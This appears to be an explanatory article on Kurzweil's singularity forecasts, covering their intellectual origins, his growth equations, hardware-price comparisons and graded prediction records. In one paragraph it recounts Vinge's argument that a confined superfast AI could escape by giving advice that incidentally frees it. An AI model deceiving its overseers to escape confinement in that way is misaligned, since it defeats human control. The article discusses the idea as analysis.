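# Kurzweil's Singularity Thesis and the Public Debate About It: Who Has Taken Part and Who Has Been Left Out

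## What is the singularity, and how did Kurzweil become its best-known advocate?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence drives technology to change so fast that past experience won't help people predict what life will be like afterward. A handful of mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them by 2045. His books brought the idea to company heads, newspapers and general readers. People have since argued about whether the forecast is sound and who has had a say in it.

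The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite limit. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the example of y = 1/x, where y grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero itself. Astrophysicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in theory. An event horizon surrounds that centre, and light cannot cross it from within, so nobody outside can see what happens behind it. Writers on technology have borrowed both ideas, unbounded growth and the horizon, often without saying which they meant.

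### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, though Kurzweil prints the line as von Neumann's own words. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the subject seems to have been change in general.

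In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes his prediction in a timeline of early arguments. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion." The loop that would cause it, in which AI systems design better AI systems that in turn design better ones, is now called recursive self-improvement. The result would be superintelligence, a machine intelligence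 that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every mental task.

The philosopher David Chalmers later analyzed the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from a machine that people have built and that is better than any person at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than the best that people could design. Because people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for its successor. Chalmers divides the argument into three premises: AI will reach human level, it will then pass the most intelligent human, and it will then go on to superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the brightest person as that person is above a mouse. He adds to each premise the condition that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He also grants that the argument assumes one can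 measure intelligence and compare it across very different systems.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Machines could keep getting better without improvement running away, because if each gain is smaller than the one before, progress can level off. Different parts of the loop also move at different speeds. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, and expects software to have the shortest delays, since training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

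In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to drop this condition, and Kurzweil and Chalmers both end the quotation before it. Later writers also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good guessed that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, which has held up much better than his prediction that someone would more likely than not build it before 2000.

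Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt to do so in print. The text people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In it, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

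He saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the brain directly. The first three depend heavily on better hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware over previous decades was most of his evidence for the date. If the singularity could not happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of such complicated machines.

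Vinge argued by analogy that history was heading for a break. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to test each change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would surpass people as much as people surpass animals, and existing models of the future would be useless. He thought science-fiction writers, whose job was to extrapolate, had noticed this first, as they began to run into "an opaque wall across the future".

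In the essay, Vinge said he thought human extinction was possible. He doubted that anyone could confine a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers, since it would have years of its own time to think of helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. He also argued that laws against building such a mind would only ensure that somebody else built it first. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence might be safer, until a reviewer of his draft pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite", an objection Vinge included in the essay but did not resolve.

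### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for at least three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, distinguished them in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded.

| Idea | Modest version | Strong version | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions | Kurzweil |
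| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being as smart as they are | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to the limits of physics | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecast that extends today's computing curve to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress outpaces the old curve once machines do the designing.

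Kurzweil has a partial answer to each point. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the question-and-answer text that accompanied the 2005 book, he concedes that it is hard to see past the horizon, but notes that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. The comparison is a little generous to his case, because physicists can rely on a tested theory of gravity and there is no such theory of superhuman minds. He also argues that self-improving machines would keep the curve going, taking over when human designers became too slow to sustain the acceleration. This is coherent, but it leaves open whether the curve would keep its old course or bend sharply upwards.

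Only one version earns the name in the mathematician's sense. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, writing in 1985, and to an early essay of Yudkowsky's. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and suppose the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

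2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Four years after the start, speed has passed every finite limit. As Chalmers says, infinite speed is physically impossible, but the process might still continue up to the limit that physics allows. In Kurzweil's more modest account, growth stays finite throughout, and events would look like a break in history to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

The differences matter when someone announces that the singularity has arrived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did so in July 2026 and described the transition as a single exponential curve without one decisive tipping point. His claim makes sense if the singularity means accelerating change. It is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view, which centers on a moment after which the old models fail.

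*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), written for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, drew on several years of conferences and a volume of essays in which critics answered each author. To clarify the vocabulary, Eden identified three elements that careful accounts of the singularity share. Acceleration is faster and faster growth in some quantity, which was intelligence for Good and the number of calculations a dollar buys for Kurzweil. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, modeled on the event horizon. Superintelligence, in Eden's usage, covers enhanced people as well as machines, at a level where IQ scores stop meaning anything. This definition excludes some views. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he regards the next step as no more important than earlier leaps in complexity. Von Neumann's remark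 is also excluded because it lacks the element of superintelligence.

Eden's other distinction, between two meanings of "singularity", has mattered more in the public debate. Some writers use the word for artificially intelligent software surpassing people, which they often regard as a threat to human existence. Others use it for intelligence amplification, in which people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and they usually describe the end of disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blames this double meaning for much of the confusion in the press, where the same word can appear in warnings about one and promises of the other.

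He counts Kurzweil among the amplifiers, a label that fits the outcome Kurzweil predicts better than the steps he expects to lead there. Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level first, through a detailed understanding of the brain. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would then connect people's brains to such machines, and during the 2030s the machine part of human intelligence would come to outweigh the biological part. Kurzweil thus predicts both of Eden's scenarios, one after the other, and his hopes for the second depend on the first going well.

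### The inventor as forecaster

Kurzweil was born in New York in 1948 to Jewish parents who had left Austria just before the Second World War. As a teenager, he played a piano piece on national television that had been composed by a computer he had built. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1974 founded a company that developed the first software able to recognise printed text in any normal typeface. Two years later, he and leaders of the National Federation of the Blind presented a tabletop-sized machine that scanned a page and read it aloud. The musician Stevie Wonder used the first production model, and his complaints about electronic instruments then prompted Kurzweil to build the K250, a 1984 synthesizer that imitated a grand piano. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on machine learning and language.

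Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that inventors' devices usually work, but most inventors fail because the market is not ready for them. He began to model how fast different technologies improve so that he could time his own products, and his interest in the subject grew beyond that purpose.

Kurzweil makes his argument in five books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) predicted that machines would go well beyond human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was a best-seller, and *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a profile, credited it with reviving a long-neglected debate about machine intelligence. Kurzweil was using Vinge's term "singularity" by February 2001, when Molloy's *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* (2001) copied an online summary of his forthcoming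 book to a mailing list. That book, *The Singularity Is Near*, was published in 2005. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) presents a theory of how the brain recognises patterns and argues that machines could copy its design. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats his two dates.

According to Chalmers, Kurzweil's 2005 book and Vinge's essay popularized the word "singularity". Most academics had avoided the subject, perhaps because it was so speculative, and the discussion took place in internet forums, workshops and popular books. As a well-known inventor with a record of working products, Kurzweil would have had few rivals there.

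Kurzweil was also more specific than Vinge, who gave a window of twenty-five years and based it largely on computer hardware. Kurzweil named particular years and printed more than forty graphs, which he connected through his "law of accelerating returns," the claim that technology speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. These details made his argument easier for readers to check and dispute than a description of the future as unknowable.

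The merger of humans and machines matters more to Kurzweil's appeal. Vinge had listed it as one of several possible paths, but Kurzweil sees it as the direction of history. He predicts that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, and that future machines will count as human even if they are not biological. This places him within transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities. A narrower term is "singularitarian", which means someone who expects the singularity and thinks people should work to make it come about well. Kurzweil defines the term slightly differently, as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life, which assumes that the singularity will happen.

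Kurzweil's vision is largely optimistic, though not quite "unclouded", as Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* calls it. He describes the coming period as neither utopian nor dystopian, warns that a terrorist could engineer a deadly virus, and accepts that the singularity will also amplify destructive impulses. But he gives far more space to its promises, including that people will live as long as they want and that technology will overcome pollution and poverty. To people who decline enhancement, he writes, superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants, and will need only a trivial part of their powers to look after them. Vinge had earlier imagined much the same arrangement for unenhanced people as part of the best outcome one could ask for.

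## What exactly does Kurzweil claim, and how does he reach his dates?

Kurzweil's forecast starts from the price of computing. If a fixed sum of money buys more calculations per second every year, it will eventually buy as many as a human brain performs. He reaches the dates 2029 and 2045 by adding assumptions about how soon scientists will understand the brain well enough to copy its methods, and about how much machine intelligence it would take to transform society. His evidence is strongest for computing prices, where he has a century of data, and weaker for the later assumptions.

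### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the essay that sets out most of the argument, Kurzweil presents his law as a claim about evolution in general, in which he includes technology. Each stage supplies better tools for the next, he argues, so the "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each unit of time. His favorite example is computer design. In *Celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, Kurzweil (2020) recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later designers had computers work out many of the details.

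Kurzweil adds another feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He argues that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, a pattern called double exponential growth, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Kurzweil applies the law to the history of life and technology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. The printing press took about a century to spread, and mobile phones took a few years. His 2005 book divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. He places the present in the epoch of technology. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects the merger epoch to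 begin when a machine matches human intelligence in 2029.

He also estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 years if each decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, but about 14,800 if the rate rises smoothly. A bigger problem is that paradigm shifts have no agreed unit, so this figure is much less certain than anything he derives from computer prices.

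### One curve through five kinds of computer

The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed amount of money buys, because this measure also captures improvements in how engineers arrange and use the transistors.

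For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his points curved upward. Speed per $1,000 had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

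The curve runs through five technologies. The electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census came first, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and that the approaching plateau leads people to invest in a replacement. In the 1950s, for instance, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a niche in portable radios.

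This makes the law hard to refute by pointing to the end of any one technology. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and thought that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. A plateau with no successor technology would count against him, and one of the main disputes about the law is whether a successor must always appear.

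### The model in the 2005 appendix

Kurzweil turned this reasoning into equations in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. The c's are constants. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

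V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is an ordinary exponential:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Here W₀ is knowledge at the start. Kurzweil considers V = c₁W conservative, because the effects of independent innovations usually multiply rather than add. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's usefulness, together they quadruple it.

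An ordinary exponential has a fixed doubling time, however, and his data showed a shrinking one. He therefore adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W and integrating gives

ln W = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t) + constant.

In the appendix, the logarithm of knowledge grows exponentially, so knowledge itself grows as a double exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential. Computing speed is proportional to knowledge, so it grows the same way. Kurzweil was also aiming for a double exponential in his 2001 essay, but its final formula is wrong because it raises a single exponential to a multiple of time, t. This puts t² in the exponent, so the growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially.

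The appendix also reaches a double exponential by another route. Kurzweil argues that each user of a network gains in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so a network of n users is worth about n·log n in total. If knowledge benefits in the same way, he writes, then

dW/dt = W + W ln W,

and he gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). This is a small slip. Let u = ln W, so that du/dt is dW/dt divided by W. For exp(e^t), u is e^t and du/dt equals u, which is what the equation dW/dt = W ln W requires. The printed equation requires du/dt = 1 + u. Its solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting point. That is still a double exponential, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

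### Why the curve never reaches infinity

The exponential and the exponential of an exponential can both reach extremely large values, but they stay finite at every date, so neither curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Kurzweil knew that slightly different assumptions would produce a mathematical singularity. The appendix includes the case dW/dt = W^a, in which knowledge (W) reaches infinity at a finite time whenever a is greater than 1. With a = 2, W = 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Kurzweil rejects such models because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential fits the data. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he estimates that the universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, a finite limit that would look infinite to people today.

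Hans Moravec, a roboticist who later reviewed the book's scientific content for Kurzweil, had worked on the same problem six years earlier. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) started by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed, or V = e^W. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t, which rises slowly for a long time and becomes infinite at t = 0.

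Moravec thought this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and he weakened the assumption to see when the infinity would disappear. It disappeared at V = W, the case that Kurzweil later used. It came back when he supposed that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that the world's total computing power grows as its square. People contribute as well, at a steady rate of 1:

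V = W²

dW/dt = V + 1 = W² + 1

Separating the variables gives dW/(W² + 1) = dt, and the solution is W = tan(t). The tangent reaches infinity at t = π/2, so this model has a singularity in the strict sense.

The two men differ mainly over what makes the stock of computers grow. Kurzweil's N grows exponentially regardless of knowledge, while Moravec's number of computers rises with knowledge. If N in Kurzweil's equation is made proportional to knowledge, W, as Moravec assumes, then dW/dt becomes proportional to W², and W reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil's own statement of the law, in which better technology attracts more resources, is arguably closer to Moravec's version than to the equation in Kurzweil's appendix. Kurzweil's curve stays finite because he assumes that investment grows independently of knowledge, and the case for that assumption rests on physical limits and the fit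 to past data.

The finite curve matches how he expects events to feel. The New Republic's *The Prophet* describes his trend as racing toward Good's intelligence explosion. But according to *Kurzweil's law*, other singularitarians thought him somewhat conservative in 2005 because he expected a "soft takeoff", a steep climb without a sudden jump.

### Putting a number on the brain

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2005 book has two figures, depending on how closely a machine must copy the brain:

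- **Functional simulation**, which reproduces what each brain region does, needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
- **Detailed simulation**, which also reproduces the important behavior of every neuron and connection, needs about 10¹⁹. Kurzweil gets this from 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal.

He uses the lower figure for his dates. Multiplying it by ten billion, a round number for the human population, gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together.

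The appendix then fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys,

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

In 1900, the inner power equals 1, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or about one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000, the inner power is 3.4, so S is 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. In 2023, the inner power is 3.4^1.23, or about 4.505, so S is 10^(27.03 − 11), or 10^16.03, which means $1,000 buys enough computing power to match Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. The same steps give the other dates.

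| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months | |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months | One brain, functionally simulated |
| 2032 | 10^19.2 | 10 months | One brain, simulated in detail |
| 2037 | 10^21.1 | 9 months | One brain for a cent |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months | A fortieth of all human brains |
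| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 8 months | All human brains |

Kurzweil says that even a large error in his estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain would move his dates by only a few years. This is true on his curve, where detailed simulation takes a thousand times more computing than functional simulation but arrives less than nine years later. But the delay is that short only because the curve assumes that the computing a dollar buys doubles very quickly, and actual prices have not fallen that fast.

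The research group Epoch AI measured the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It counts in bit-operations, so one operation on eight-bit numbers counts as eight. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. Dividing by eight and multiplying by 1,000 gives the comparison with Kurzweil's formula:

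| | Formula, per $1,000 | Measured, per $1,000 (eight-bit operations) | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ | about 150 times |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | nearly 300 times |

Counting sixteen-bit operations instead would double the gap. Even the best-value chip, a Google design that Epoch AI prices at what Google pays its manufacturers, falls short by a factor of more than 100. If Kurzweil's $1,000 is in dollars of about the year 2000, adjusting for inflation narrows the gap by less than a factor of two. Nor can he appeal to the efficiency of specialized chips, because his projection from 2000 onward already assumed machines built for neural-network arithmetic, as AI chips are, and he took such machines to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing.

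Computing power per dollar has also grown more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3, compared with every 11 months in the formula. Progress was uneven, nearly flat until mid-2024 and then very fast as a new generation of Nvidia chips became dominant. If the average pace held, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second between about 2036 and 2038, about fourteen years later than the formula predicts.

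If a $1,000 computer matches the brain's processing power later than Kurzweil predicted, that doesn't settle much about his 2029 date for human-level AI, because AI companies buy chips by the thousand. The delay matters more for how soon ordinary people could own such a machine.

### From hardware to 2029

Kurzweil accepts that a machine needs the right software as well as enough hardware to reach human-level intelligence. In 2001 and 2005, his main plan was to copy that software from the brain. He described researchers slicing and scanning frozen brains, then using sharper scanners on living ones, and by about 2030 sending robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record every important detail.

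Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is complicated but manageable. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he estimated in one of the republished essays that it would compress to 23 million because much of it repeats. The brain's design has to fit within those 23 million bytes. An adult brain holds far more information, which Kurzweil attributes to experience organizing a partly random network that the genome sets up. The small genome is a good reason to think the starting design is simple, but it doesn't show how hard that design is to find.

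*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, traces the timing to a set of growth rates. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that databases of brain scans grow about as fast, and that working models follow soon after the data. He concludes that the hardware and software will be ready by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. His formula gives 2023 as the year when a brain's worth of hardware will cost $1,000, but no equation yields 2029. The additional six years are a judgment about how long the software will take.

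In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also described another route, which he gave less attention. He suggested training large neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells, to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature. This is much closer than brain scanning to how companies later built large language models.

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a valid Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people by text and try to tell which is which. He has bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones. Kurzweil also thinks a machine that could pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away. The 2029 machine would therefore already be far better than the best people in most fields.

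### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil puts the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and treats it as fixed, since brains don't get faster from one generation to the next. He argues that machine computing has no such limit and must eventually overtake human intelligence. He expects people to keep up by linking their brains to the machines during the 2030s.

Kurzweil calculates the 2045 date in his chapter on hardware, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". As AI Impacts reconstructs it, he supposes that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and that the world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined. He doesn't call this a singularity, because he thinks the expansion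 of intelligence is not yet profound enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new machines would again provide a billion times that, or a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Readers often misunderstand Kurzweil's claim that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The figure refers to everything the world builds that year, at a cost of about a trillion dollars. By the appendix's formula, $1,000 would not buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains until about 2066.

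Even on the correct reading, the appendix doesn't quite support the 2045 date. Its formula gives 10^24.4 for $1,000 in that year. Multiplying by a billion and dividing by 10²⁶ puts the year's new machines at about 24 million times all human brains, roughly a fortieth of the billion the chapter claims. The formula doesn't reach the full billion until near the end of 2048. For 10¹⁷, the chapter's date is later than the formula's: the chapter gives the early 2030s, and the formula gives about 2026.

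Four years is not much in a forecast this long, but the choice of a billion is a bigger problem. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why society should be transformed in the mid-2040s and not in the early 2030s, when the machines produced in a single year match all human brains. It suggests that a billion might be an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil counts the machines built in one year when he should count all the machines running, though the two numbers are probably similar if hardware wears out quickly. Machines' advantages over people in some areas, such as accuracy, also don't show that they are better overall.

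Sales of AI chips give a rough idea of where the world is on this path. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly data, buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on chips that can perform roughly 3 × 10²² eight-bit operations per second, about 1/3,000 of Kurzweil's figure for humanity. That was three times the computing capacity sold in 2024. At the same pace, annual sales would reach 10²⁶ operations per second in about 2032, when he expected. But that year's chips would cost about $6 trillion, six times what he allowed for. So far, higher spending has made up for slower gains in computing per dollar.

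### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the dates 2029 and 2045, the six epochs and the law of accelerating returns. He is also more explicit that "singularity" is a metaphor, which he uses because people today can't comprehend so large a change.

Kurzweil's curve has changed shape. In 2001 he stressed that his points did not fall on a straight line. In his 2024 book he describes price-performance from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which agrees with his figure that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. His 2005 formula would have given an increase of more than 200,000 times.

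Some acceleration remains in his data. He reports that computing per dollar has risen 1.6 trillion-fold since 1959 and 11,200-fold since 2005, which implies an average doubling time of about twenty months before 2005 and sixteen after. That is a much smaller speed-up than he saw in 2001, when he thought the doubling time had already fallen to a year.

Kurzweil also seems to have lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. The blogger polymath07 (2024), comparing the two books, reports that he now puts it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. If so, the change makes up for most of the shortfall in hardware. The AI chips that $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 provide less than 2 percent of the brain's capacity if it is 10¹⁶, but roughly all of it if it is 10¹⁴. Kurzweil may have good reasons for the lower number, since estimates of the brain's capacity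 vary widely. Still, his dates have stayed the same while both the growth rate and the brain estimate changed, which suggests that the dates depend less on the calculation than its precision implies.

He has also lowered his estimate of how much the singularity will increase human intelligence. In an earlier interview in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he said that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His 2024 figure, also for 2045, is a millionfold, or "many millions-fold" in one passage.

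The book relies much more on neural networks as the way to human-level software. Kurzweil says researchers had the basic idea by the 1960s but lacked the computing power to use it until the 2010s, so he attributes the networks' success to the trend his price curve describes. According to the blogger Wink's notes on the book, Kurzweil lists memory for context, common sense and social interaction as AI's remaining weaknesses, and considers AI's ability to write its own software the most important gap to close for the singularity.

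Other forecasters had by then moved closer to Kurzweil's prediction. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast put human-level machines around 2060. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus reached 2029 in May 2022 and was later as early as 2026. Kurzweil remarks that this technically put him among the people who expect slow progress.

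## How have the forecasts fared, and do the objections hold?

In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two of those dates have passed, and scores for his predictions range from 7 percent correct to 94 percent, the higher figure coming from one of his own counts. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what he meant. But volunteers who used the same five-point scale for both dates rated his 2019 predictions well below those for 2009. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks better than most of his predictions for 2019, because AI has advanced quickly since 2019.

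### The scores

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a couple of years. If those 12 count as correct, his score is 86 percent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count, in which he found 108 predictions in the book and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a score of 94 percent.

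Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, was not satisfied with the existing ratings, so he recruited volunteers through Reddit and Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he describes splitting Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and giving each volunteer a different random order, so that nobody could choose the easy ones. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up did the work.

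*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports the results. The nine volunteers made 531 judgments, rating 42 percent "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false", and couldn't decide on the rest. One person assessed all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the judgments, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the totals. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, though Armstrong and his colleagues trust its results less because the order wasn't randomized.

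In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people, 24 of whom judged every statement, made 3,078 judgments in total. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

The lowest score comes from the blogger Dan Luu, who compared well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions*. An admirer had cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as proof of the 86 percent figure. Luu graded that list and found 7 percent of the predictions accurate.

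| Who graded | Predictions | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | For 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | For 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | | 7% | |

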